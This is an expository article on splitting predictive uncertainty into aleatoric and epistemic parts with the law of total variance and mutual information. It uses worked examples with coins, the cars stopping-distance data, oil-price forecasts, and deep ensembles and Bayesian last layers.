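# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in deep ensembles and Bayesian last layers: what the law of total variance licenses

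## Predictions, models and two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty quantification is the study of how far a prediction may be from the truth. Researchers in deep learning, the study of neural networks with many layers, commonly divide a prediction's uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is the share they attribute to randomness in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty is the share they attribute to not knowing which model is right. They usually add that more data will shrink the epistemic share and leave the aleatoric share unchanged, and they justify the division by citing the law of total variance, a theorem of elementary probability. The theorem is undisputed, but its implications for a particular network are less clear because designers differ in which quantities they treat as unknown.

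### One prediction, two reasons for a wide error bar

R Documentation's *Speed and Stopping Distances of Cars* describes a teaching dataset of 50 observations from the 1920s, each recording a car's speed and the distance it took to stop. Four observations are at 14 miles per hour, with stopping distances of 26, 36, 60 and 80 feet. A least-squares line fitted to all 50 observations predicts a stopping distance of 41 feet at 15 miles per hour, and the standard 95 per cent prediction interval for the next stop at that speed runs from 10 to 73 feet.

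Most of that width comes from variation between stops. Cars travelling at the same speed differ in their tyres, brakes, roads and drivers, and the dataset records none of this, so the scatter would remain even if we knew the right line exactly. The line is also uncertain, because it is estimated from only 50 points. This matters little at 15 miles per hour, where the 95 per cent interval for the height of the line is only 37 to 46 feet. It matters more at 30 miles per hour, because no car in the data went faster than 25. The interval there is 87 to 113 feet, about three times as wide. More test stops would narrow the interval for the line but have almost no effect on the scatter.

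The error bar on a model's prediction can affect how closely one car may follow another. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) describes a use case in which the safe gap is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance, and a learned component estimates the road friction under the leading car. Underestimating friction is the dangerous mistake because the leading car then stops in a shorter distance than the system expected, and the gap is too small. If the error bar on the friction estimate is wide, an engineer would want to know whether friction varies that much on such roads or whether the training data included few of them, since new recordings help only with a shortage of data.

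### From scatter to a predictive distribution

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. The four stops at 14 miles per hour have a mean of 50.5 feet and a variance of about 443 square feet; the square root, the standard deviation, is about 21 feet. Variance needs outcomes that are numbers. For outcomes that are categories, such as "stops in time" and "does not", the usual measure is entropy,

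$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of category $c$. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally probable. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 50–50 has an entropy of 0.69 and a forecast of 90–10 an entropy of 0.33.

A model family is a set of candidate models that differ in the values of some parameters. For the cars it contains every straight line, each with its own slope and intercept. A Bayesian analyst puts a probability distribution over the parameters before seeing any data, the prior, and then updates it to the posterior: multiply each candidate's prior probability by the probability that the candidate gave to the observed data, and rescale so that the total is one. With $w$ for the parameters and $D$ for the training data,

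$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w).$$

A narrow posterior means that few candidates are still plausible. To predict the outcome $y$ for a new input $x$, the analyst averages over the candidates, each weighted by its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw .$$

This average is the predictive distribution, and its variance includes both the scatter around the line and the uncertainty about the line itself. In the least-squares fit to the cars data, uncertainty about the line accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance at 15 miles per hour and about 15 per cent at 30.

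A model family is misspecified when no member matches the true process. Straight lines with constant scatter are an example. At 5 miles per hour, the 95 per cent interval for stopping distance extends down to minus 30 feet, although a stopping distance cannot be negative. More test stops would not fix this.

A neural network puts a far more flexible function in place of the line. Its parameters, the weights, sit in layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. The numbers that the last hidden layer computes from an input are the network's features, and the final layer turns these into a prediction. An ordinary regression network outputs one number. To express scatter as well, Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, split the end of the network so that it outputs two, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$.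 Training minimises the average over the examples of

$$\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x).$$

The training examples have no variance labels, so the network learns the variance from this loss alone. If the predicted mean is off by 20 feet, the loss is 4.30 for a predicted standard deviation of 10 feet and 3.81 for one of 40 feet. It reaches its minimum, 3.50, at 20 feet, where the standard deviation equals the error. Too small a variance inflates the squared-error term, and too large a variance inflates the logarithm. Over many similar inputs, the best variance is therefore the average squared error, whatever caused the errors. Statisticians call noise that varies with the input heteroscedastic and noise that is the same everywhere homoscedastic. Kendall and Gal give the example of estimating depth from a photograph, where they expect confident predictions for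 a richly textured scene with strong vanishing lines and very uncertain ones for a blank wall.

### Where the distinction comes from

Structural reliability engineers were separating "aleatory" from epistemic uncertainty before the distinction became common in deep learning. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) traces the distinction's entry into machine learning through a 2009 engineering paper, Kendall and Gal's paper, and a survey by Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman. Young then proves that the usual definition and the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty can conflict.

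Kendall and Gal define aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, such as sensor noise, which more data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty in the model's parameters, reflecting our ignorance of which model generated the data, and it "can be explained away given enough data". They argue that the very large datasets common in computer vision already remove most epistemic uncertainty, so designers gain most from modelling aleatoric uncertainty. But aleatoric uncertainty alone is not enough to identify out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. In their street scenes, the aleatoric estimate was higher at the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera. When the network failed to find the footpath in one scene, the epistemic estimate was high but the aleatoric estimate was not.

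*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure of both answers, but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word. The survey calls uncertainty that more information could remove epistemic, and the rest aleatoric. It divides epistemic uncertainty into two parts. Approximation uncertainty is the gap between the trained model and the best model in the family, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Model uncertainty is the gap between the best model in the family and the best possible predictor, and it comes from the choice of family. In the car example, data from more stops reduce approximation uncertainty, but model uncertainty remains because the model is still a straight line. Hüllermeier and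 Waegeman think that model uncertainty essentially disappears for neural networks because the family is so flexible, provided that other assumptions hold, such as that the data source does not change.

A system that must act at once may have no use for the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as Bayesians often say. The distinction matters when the system can decline to answer, postpone the decision or collect more data.

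*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) defines the distinction relative to a modeller's choices. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. The two terms make unambiguous sense only "within the confines of a model of analysis", a phrase that Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote with approval. In the stopping-distance example, as long as speed is the only input, differences between wet and dry roads are part of the scatter, and an analyst using that model will rightly call them aleatory. Adding road surface as an input makes some of the scatter predictable. If the data then include only three wet stops, the analyst has a new epistemic uncertainty about how wet roads behave. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use two overlapping classes, which become separable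 once a second feature is available, to show that extra features tend to lower the aleatoric part and raise the epistemic part, since the richer model needs more data to fit.

The distinction is still meaningful, because once the inputs, the model family and the source of data are fixed, we can ask which part of the error bar would remain with unlimited data. But whether some uncertainty is irreducible then depends on those choices as much as on the world, so Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split of a network's predictive entropy "a modeling convention". Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, point out that engineers estimate the randomness of the wind load on a building from historical records, so their description of the aleatory part is itself uncertain and improves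 with data. The same is true of a network's estimate $\sigma^2(x)$, which it learns from examples.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still had a practical reason to care about the labels, because epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another. Suppose a hundred cars keep their distance using the same fitted line for stopping distance. Scatter makes some cars stop long and others short, and these deviations largely cancel over the hundred. But if the line is ten feet too low, the error is the same for every car. A risk analyst who treated that error as independent noise would badly underestimate the chance of many collisions on the same day.

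The predictive distribution alone cannot show which kind of uncertainty is present. Hüllermeier and Waegeman demonstrate this with two coins, one known to be fair and one with an unknown bias, where every value from 0 to 1 is equally probable. The predictive probability of heads is one half for both, because averaging over the possible biases gives $\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = 1/2$, so the variance and entropy of the next toss are also the same. Telling the coins apart requires looking at how much the candidate models differ from one another before they are averaged. For a neural network, this requires a set of candidate models, which deep ensembles and Bayesian last layers produce in different ways.

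### Deep ensembles and Bayesian last layers

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that share an architecture and a training set and differ only in their random seeds, which set each network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, offered it as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. It doesn't require specifying a prior or computing a posterior. They also tried bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the training set, but it made the results worse, because a resample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples and deep networks do better with more. They recommend five equally weighted members, each of which outputs a mean and a variance. An ensemble of $M$ members needs $M$ times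 the computation, memory and storage of one network, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond five members.

A Bayesian last layer uses a single network and places a posterior on the weights of its final layer only. *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024) models a regression outcome as $w^{\top}\phi(x)$ plus Gaussian noise, where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features and $w$ the final-layer weights. Only $w$ and the noise are random. Each earlier weight has one fixed value, which the designer may train together with the last layer or take, frozen, from a pretrained network. With the features fixed, the model is a linear regression like the one for the cars, with many learned features in place of speed. The predictive distribution therefore has an exact formula once the distribution of $w$ is known, and evaluating it takes one pass through the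 network. The extra computation grows at most with the square of the number of features, which Harrison and colleagues consider almost negligible. The method needs so little computation because it ignores uncertainty about the features themselves.

Deep ensembles and Bayesian last layers both split predictive variance into the average of the candidate models' predicted variances and the variance of their predicted means. The candidates in a deep ensemble are whole networks trained from different random seeds, while those in a Bayesian last layer share one fixed set of features and differ only in their final-layer weights. Does the formula mean the same thing in both methods?

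## What the law of total variance says

Let $W$ be the conditioning variable, the unknown quantity whose value an analyst holds fixed while splitting. For the cars data it is the slope and intercept of the line, and for a neural network it is usually the weights. If $Y$ is the outcome at input $x$ and $D$ is the training data, the law of total variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x,D)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x,W)\mid D\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,W]\mid D\big).$$

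The first term on the right is the within-model variance, which is the average of the candidates' predicted variances. The second is the between-model variance, which is the variance of their predicted means. Suppose two equally probable models predict a car's stopping distance, one with a mean of 40 feet and a standard deviation of 10 feet, the other with a mean of 60 feet and a standard deviation of 20 feet. The within-model variance is (100 + 400)/2 = 250 square feet. The between-model variance is 100 square feet, because each mean lies 10 feet from the overall mean of 50. The predictive variance is therefore 350 square feet, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 19 feet.

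The proof of the law uses neither the idea of aleatoric uncertainty nor that of epistemic uncertainty, but some papers label the law's two terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" directly. *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) does this in forecasting how insulation material degrades, and *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) does it for networks whose weight distribution depends on the input.

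### The proof and its one condition

Write $m(W)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,W]$ for the mean that a candidate predicts, and $\mu$ for the mean of the predictive distribution, which is the average of $m(W)$ over the posterior. The distance of an outcome from $\mu$ is then a sum:

$$Y-\mu=\big(Y-m(W)\big)+\big(m(W)-\mu\big).$$

We square both sides and average, first over outcomes with $W$ fixed and then over $W$. With $W$ fixed, $m(W)-\mu$ is constant and $Y-m(W)$ averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes. This leaves the average of $(Y-m(W))^2$, which is the within-model variance, plus the average of $(m(W)-\mu)^2$, which is the between-model variance.

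The law's only condition is that $Y$ has finite variance. This can fail even when every candidate predicts a finite variance, because the average over candidates may be infinite. *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance* (Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke, 2026) gives the example of a normal model with unknown noise. Its within-model variance is $\beta/(\alpha-1)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are parameters of the posterior, and is finite only if $\alpha$ exceeds one. *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Gruber and Buettner, 2023) extends the law to a wider family of measures of spread.

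The formula above also requires $Y$ to be independent of the data $D$ given $W$. Someone who knew the true line and the true scatter would learn nothing more about the next stop from the 50 recorded ones. If the data carry information about $Y$ that $W$ does not, the inner mean and variance must be conditioned on $D$ as well as $W$, and the law holds in that form.

The law holds for any joint distribution of $Y$ and $W$, even one that badly misdescribes the process behind the data, because the proof doesn't compare the model with that process. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) states the law for any outcome with finite variance and any information that an analyst might condition on. An analyst can therefore make either term zero, for any prediction, by choosing $W$. If $W$ is a constant, all candidates are the same, $m(W)=\mu$,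 and all the variance is within-model. If $W$ is the outcome $Y$ itself, no variance remains once $W$ is known, so all of it is between-model.

### One coin, several splits

Count heads as 1 and tails as 0. A coin whose probability of heads is $\theta$ has mean $\theta$ and variance $\theta(1-\theta)$, so with $W=\theta$ the law becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]+\operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

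For a coin known to be fair, this is 1/4 + 0. If a coin instead has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, each candidate model predicts the toss with certainty, so the within-model variance is zero. $\theta$ is either 0 or 1 and has variance 1/4, so the split is 0 + 1/4. Sale and colleagues require any measure of aleatoric uncertainty to be zero in such a case, and prove that the within-model variance meets this requirement.

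Hüllermeier and Waegeman's coin of unknown bias falls in between. Its within-model variance is

$$\int_0^1\theta(1-\theta)\,d\theta=\tfrac12-\tfrac13=\tfrac16,$$

and the variance of $\theta$, which is uniform between 0 and 1, is 1/12. Since 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4, the three totals agree although the splits differ.

In that comparison $W$ was always the bias, and only the beliefs about it changed. The split also changes if the beliefs stay put and $W$ changes. For the coin of unknown bias:

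| Conditioning variable $W$ | Within-model variance | Between-model variance |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1/4 | 0 |
| Whether the bias is above one half | 3/16 | 1/16 |
| The exact bias | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| The next toss itself | 0 | 1/4 |

In the second row, an analyst who knew only whether the bias was above or below one half would put the probability of heads at 3/4 if it was above and 1/4 if it was below. The toss has variance 3/16 in either case. The two means each lie 1/4 from one half, so the variance of the means is 1/16.

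In *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, Dustin and Clarke (2024) use the term "conservation law" to mean that the total variance stays constant. Once the analyst has fixed the joint distribution and the data, the predictive variance is one number, and each choice of $W$ divides it differently. They let $W$ be any modelling choice, such as which variables to include in a regression, and write that conditioning variables "need not have any correlate in reality".

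In some cases, two choices of $W$ are both reasonable, unlike the choice in the last row of the table, which may look like a trick because nobody would call the next toss a parameter. Chaudhuri and colleagues analyse a count that arises in two stages, which can be illustrated with lorries passing a roadside sensor. Lorries pass at an unknown average rate per hour, and the number in a particular hour follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts, whose variance equals its mean. The sensor detects each lorry with probability one half, and $Y$ is the number it detects in the next hour. Suppose the analyst's posterior for the rate has mean 20 and variance 4.

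The variance of $Y$ is then 11. Chance in detection contributes 5, hour-to-hour variation in traffic 5, and uncertainty about the rate 1. If $W$ is the rate, the within-model variance is 10 and the between-model variance is 1. If $W$ is the number of lorries that will pass in that hour, they are 5 and 6. The between-model share rises from 9 to 55 per cent, although the analyst's beliefs are the same in both cases. An analyst who read "between-model" as "epistemic" would have to call the hour's traffic random under the first choice of $W$ and merely unknown under the second.

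### What the between-model variance predicts

Sale and colleagues interpret the split through squared error. The best single guess at the outcome without knowing $W$ is $\mu$, and its expected squared error is the predictive variance. Someone who knew $W$ would guess $m(W)$ instead, with an expected squared error equal to the within-model variance. The between-model variance is therefore the amount by which learning $W$ would reduce the expected squared error. This holds for every $W$, even one that nobody could learn in time. For example, knowing the result of the next toss would reduce the expected squared error by the full 1/4.

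The between-model variance also has a meaning that repeated observations can test. Take two outcomes, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, at the same input, and suppose that once $W$ is known they are independent and have the same mean $m(W)$. With $W$ fixed, the average of their product is $m(W)^2$. Averaging over $W$ and subtracting the product of the overall means gives their covariance,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2\mid x,D)=\mathbb{E}[m(W)^2\mid D]-\mu^2=\operatorname{Var}\big(m(W)\mid D\big),$$

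which is the between-model variance. It measures how far the two outcomes tend to miss the prediction in the same direction.

For the coins, the average of the product is the probability of two heads in two tosses. That probability is 1/4 for the fair coin, 1/2 for the coin with identical faces, and $\int_0^1\theta^2\,d\theta=1/3$ for the coin of unknown bias. Subtracting 1/4 gives covariances of 0, 1/4 and 1/12, the same numbers as before. The probability of heads on a single toss is 1/2 under all three beliefs, but after a first head, the probability of a second is 1/2 for the fair coin, 1 for the coin with identical faces and 2/3 for the coin of unknown bias.

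The covariance explains why Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen cared about errors that many cases share. If $n$ outcomes at the same input are independent given $W$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\text{within-model variance}}{n}+\text{between-model variance}.$$

At 30 miles per hour, uncertainty about the line was about 15 per cent of the variance for one car. For the average stopping distance of a hundred cars at that speed, scatter contributes 0.85/100 of the single-car variance, but uncertainty about the line still contributes 0.15, so the total is about 0.16. Treating all the errors as independent would give 0.01, and a standard deviation about a quarter of the correct value.

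The identity requires the two outcomes to be independent given $W$, so the choice of second outcome determines which $W$ it applies to. In the lorry example, detections in two different hours share only the rate, and their covariance is 1. Detections by two sensors that cover the same hour and miss lorries independently share the number of passing lorries, and their covariance is 6. Each covariance equals the between-model variance when $W$ is the shared quantity. The identity does not apply when $W$ is the next toss of a fair coin. The between-model variance would then be 1/4, but two tosses have zero covariance, because knowing the first does not fix the mean of the second.

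Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use the covariance to estimate a trained model's epistemic uncertainty. A model may predict heads with a probability of 50 per cent because the coin is fair, or because the model cannot distinguish between two coins with opposite biases. Either way the model can be calibrated, meaning that heads come up half the time when it predicts 50 per cent. They therefore collect two independent outcomes for each input and train the model to predict the pair. They prove that if the predictions for pairs are calibrated, the predicted covariance equals the variance of the true probabilities among the inputs that the model cannot distinguish.

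*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to numerical outcomes. It also proves that if an engineer has only one outcome per input, as in most datasets, and copies it into both places, the covariance equals the total variance and the split is lost. In both papers, $W$ denotes which of several indistinguishable inputs the model has received, not the model's weights, so the between-part can be large even for a single network with fixed weights. A between-part computed from a posterior over weights measures a different quantity, and the two need not agree.

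### Two nested unknowns

Analysts often have two unknowns, one inside the other, such as which model to use and what its parameters are. Call the outer one $A$ and the inner one $B$. Apply the law with $W=A$, then apply it again to the variance that remains when $A$ is fixed. The result has three terms:

$$\begin{aligned}\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x,D)={}&\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x,A,B)\mid D\big]\\&+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,A,B]\mid A,D)\mid D\big]\\&+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,A,D]\mid D\big).\end{aligned}$$

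The top line is the variance that remains when both unknowns are fixed. The middle line is the variance due to $B$ once $A$ is known, and the bottom line is the variance due to $A$. As before, the top two lines assume that the data provide no further information about $Y$ once $A$ and $B$ are known. With the lorries' rate as $A$ and their number as $B$, the terms are 5, 5 and 1.

The terms depend on the order of the unknowns. If the number of lorries is the outer unknown and the rate the inner one, the terms are 5, 0 and 6, because the rate adds nothing once the number is known. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that the first term is the same in either order but the other two can differ. For two unknowns, Dustin and Clarke list five splits of the same total: the two nested orders, one that treats the pair as one unknown, and two that condition on one unknown and average over the other.

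The middle line is an average of variances, so it cannot be negative, and adding an unknown to $W$ never lowers the between-model variance. In the example of the coin with unknown bias, if we already know which side of one half the bias lies on, learning its exact value moves a further 1/48 from within-model to between-model variance. This 1/48 is the variance of the bias inside its half. If an analyst leaves an unknown out of $W$ but still averages over it, the total variance does not change, and the unknown's contribution counts as within-model variance. Fixing the unknown at one value instead removes its contribution from the total.

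An oil-price forecast shows how much the choice of $W$ can change the between-part of the variance. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University ran ten econometric models under each of twelve scenarios for supply, demand and growth. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, assigned probabilities to the scenarios, weighted the models equally and computed the predictive distribution for the 1986 price of a barrel. Of its variance of 895 squared dollars, 354 came from differences between scenarios, 363 from differences between models under the same scenario, and 178 from scatter around each model's forecast. The between-part is therefore 40 per cent of the variance if $W$ is the scenario alone and 80 per cent if $W$ is the scenario together with the model.

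The forum's own report concentrated on a single reference scenario and did not estimate the scatter. Under that scenario, the ten models' forecasts had a standard deviation of only 8 dollars, a variance of 64. According to Draper, a reader who relied on that spread would have been 90 per cent confident that the 1986 price would fall between 27 and 51 dollars.

### Beliefs about noise, and the noise itself

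Under one joint distribution of $Y$ and $W$, the law guarantees that the two parts add up to the predictive variance. That distribution represents the analyst's beliefs, so the identity doesn't establish how much noise there is in the world. Sale and colleagues describe aleatoric uncertainty as "a fixed but unknown quantity". The within-model variance is an average over the values the analyst believes that quantity might take, and it can be wrong even when the model family contains the truth. For the coin of unknown bias, this average is 1/6, but the variance of the tosses is 1/4 if the coin is in fact fair and zero if it has two heads. The average is right only if the coin's probability of heads is about 0.21 or 0.79.

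Designers also make assumptions when they choose how a model can represent noise. The experiments in *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* used the same noise variance for every input, so the part labelled aleatoric was constant, and any change in predictive variance between inputs counted as epistemic by construction. If the real noise had varied with the input, the aleatoric part could not have shown it.

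A small between-part is also not evidence that the model is correct. Johnson and colleagues fitted several methods to a large sample from a process whose probabilities changed rapidly in some places and slowly in others. An ensemble and a Gaussian process classifier (a Bayesian model whose unknown is a whole function) both converged on confident predictions that were wrong where the change was rapid. The between-part was small because the candidates made similar predictions, but none matched the process.

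The total variance, like its parts, can change when the joint distribution changes. Draper also used the data available on the night before the space shuttle *Challenger*'s last launch to estimate the probability that a rubber seal in a booster joint would erode at 31 degrees Fahrenheit. Averaging over six models gave this probability a variance of 0.0473, with 29 per cent due to differences between the models. Dustin and Clarke repeated the analysis with 24 models and different numerical approximations. The variance rose to 0.116, and the share due to differences between models rose to 87 per cent. Both analyses used the same records of the 23 earlier flights, and the law holds for both.

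Even the scatter term in the oil forecast was an assumption. The forum had not estimated it, so Draper set the standard deviation around each forecast to a fraction of the forecast itself. A fraction of one quarter gives the figure of 178. Draper considered fractions from 0.05 to 0.3, which would put the term anywhere from about 7 to about 256, or from 1 to 26 per cent of the resulting total. The actual price in 1986 was about 13 dollars, below the forecast's first percentile of about 14. One miss does not refute a probabilistic forecast, but the sum of the three terms, 895, did not depend on the actual price.

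## The same split in entropy: mutual information

A classifier predicts categories, so the variance of its forecast depends on the numbers a designer assigns to them. Suppose pedestrian is 1, cyclist is 2 and car is 3. A 50–50 forecast between pedestrian and cyclist has a variance of 0.25, and a 50–50 forecast between pedestrian and car has a variance of 1. Swapping the numbers for cyclist and car would swap the variances. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it is 0.693 nats for both forecasts.

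Entropy is also related to log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct category, and entropy is the average log loss when outcomes follow the forecast. According to *probly* (2026), splitting the entropy of the averaged forecast is still standard practice.

### Deriving the split

Let $p_W(y)$ be the probability that a candidate model gives to category $y$ at input $x$, and $\bar p(y)$ its average over the posterior. The entropy of the predictive distribution is

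$$H(Y\mid x,D)=-\sum_y \bar p(y)\log\bar p(y)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y p_W(y)\log\bar p(y)\,\Big|\,D\Big].$$

Subtracting the average entropy of the candidates' own forecasts leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y p_W(y)\log\frac{p_W(y)}{\bar p(y)}\,\Big|\,D\Big].$$

The sum inside the brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the candidate's forecast lies from the average forecast. Its mean over the candidates is the mutual information $I(Y;W\mid x,D)$, so

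$$H(Y\mid x,D)=\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y\mid x,W)\mid D\big]+I(Y;W\mid x,D).$$

Mutual information is never negative. Since $\log t\le t-1$ for every positive $t$, each candidate satisfies

$$\sum_y p_W(y)\log\frac{\bar p(y)}{p_W(y)}\le\sum_y\big(\bar p(y)-p_W(y)\big)\le 0,$$

where the sums run over the categories to which that candidate gives some probability. Reversing the sign shows that every divergence is at least zero. Mutual information is zero only if all the candidates, apart from a set with zero posterior probability, make the same forecast.

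*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) points out that this form of the split, like the variance formula, assumes that $Y$ is independent of the training data given $W$.

Machine learning researchers adopted the formula to choose training data. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) sought the input whose label would most reduce the expected entropy of the posterior over parameters. Calculating this directly means computing a new posterior for every possible label of every available input. But mutual information is symmetric, so the expected drop in the entropy of $W$ from learning $Y$ equals the expected drop in the entropy of $Y$ from learning $W$. Houlsby and colleagues could therefore use the entropies of predictions under the posterior they already had. The best input is one where the averaged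 forecast is uncertain but the individual candidates give confident, conflicting forecasts, so they called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement.

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) presents both the entropy and variance splits and labels the terms of each epistemic and aleatoric. It tests the entropy split on a regression problem with 750 examples clustered around three inputs and noise that varies with the input. Mutual information was highest in the gaps between the clusters, where data were scarce, but total entropy did not identify those gaps. The paper then uses each measure to select new training data for 150 rounds. The average test log-likelihood (higher is better) was −1.79 with mutual information and −1.92 with total entropy. On a second problem, where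 total entropy and mutual information rose together, the scores were almost equal, at −2.04 and −2.06.

### The coin in entropies

For the coin of unknown bias, heads and tails are equally probable, so the total entropy is $\log 2=0.693$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The average entropy with the bias known is

$$\int_0^1\big[-\theta\log\theta-(1-\theta)\log(1-\theta)\big]\,d\theta=\tfrac14+\tfrac14=0.500,$$

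which leaves 0.193 nats of mutual information. Changing the conditioning variable moves entropy between the two parts, as it did with variance:

| Conditioning variable $W$ | Average entropy given $W$ | Mutual information | Mutual information as share of entropy | Between-model share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.693 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Whether the bias is above one half | 0.562 | 0.131 | 19% | 25% |
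| The exact bias | 0.500 | 0.193 | 28% | 33% |
| The next toss itself | 0 | 0.693 | 100% | 100% |

In the third row, both measures use the same beliefs, coin and conditioning variable, yet the share labelled epistemic is 28 per cent in entropy and 33 per cent in variance. Saying that some percentage of a prediction's uncertainty is epistemic therefore has no definite meaning unless the measure is given.

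With numerical outcomes, the between-model variance can be zero even when the mutual information is at its maximum. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) gives both splits and notes that variance can miss disagreement about the shape of a distribution. Suppose one model predicts a stopping distance of exactly 50 feet, and an equally probable model predicts 40 or 60 feet with equal probability. Both means are 50, so the between-model variance is zero. But a single stop would show which model is right, so the mutual information is 0.693, the most that two equally probable models allow. It would still be 0.693 if the second model predicted 49 or 51 feet, because entropy depends on the outcomes' probabilities and not on how far apart they are. With two categories, zero between-model variance does imply zero mutual information, because a model's mean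 determines its whole forecast.

### When equal variances give unequal information

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, relate the two measures by expanding entropy around the average forecast. The first-order terms average to zero. The second derivative of entropy with respect to the probability $p_k$ of category $k$ is $-1/p_k$, so the second-order terms give

$$I(Y;W\mid x,D)\approx\frac12\sum_k\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p_k}.$$

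With two categories, both probabilities have the same variance, and the formula becomes

$$I(Y;W\mid x,D)\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{2\bar p(1-\bar p)},$$

a form that Jain and Bates trace to David MacKay's work of 1992.

Mutual information and between-model variance can rank inputs differently. Suppose the candidates' probabilities that a pedestrian will step into the road have a standard deviation of 0.05. The mutual information is then about 0.005 nats if their average is 0.5, and about 0.014 if it is 0.1. It is larger at 0.1 because log loss is sensitive to the ratio between probabilities, and 0.15 is three times 0.05, while 0.55 is only about 1.2 times 0.45. If the standard deviation at 0.5 were 0.06, that input would have the larger between-model variance, 0.0036 against 0.0025, but still only about half the mutual information.

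The approximation is good when the candidates' probabilities are close together compared with their distance from 0 and 1. For the coin of unknown bias it gives 0.167 instead of 0.193. It fails badly if one candidate in a hundred is certain of a rare category and the other ninety-nine rule it out: the formula gives 0.5, but the mutual information is 0.056. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, propose a check for each category, the size of the third-order term relative to the second:

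$$\rho_k=\frac{\big|\mathbb{E}[(p_k-\bar p_k)^3]\big|}{3\,\bar p_k\operatorname{Var}(p_k)}.$$

They treat values above 0.3 as a warning, and the rare category in this example scores about 33.

Jain and Bates also prove the stronger result that mutual information shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number $n$ of training examples grows. This requires the examples to be independent draws from a process that the model family contains. The data must also be able to identify the true parameters, the prior must give them positive density, and the model must be smooth, with every predicted probability strictly between 0 and 1. A further condition ensures that the posterior's moments converge. Jain and Bates acknowledge that a correct model family and identifiable parameters may be unrealistic for deep networks. The expansion requires neither assumption, because it only compares two summaries of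 the same forecasts.

### Objections to the entropy measures

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the algebra but argue that its terms should not be labelled epistemic and aleatoric. They list properties that measures of each kind of uncertainty should have and check the entropy measures against them.

Wimmer and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest under complete ignorance, which they represent by a uniform distribution over the possible biases of a coin. Mutual information is only 0.193 nats in that case. It reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats for the coin with two identical faces, although someone who knows that the faces are identical knows a good deal about the coin. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between candidates rather than ignorance.

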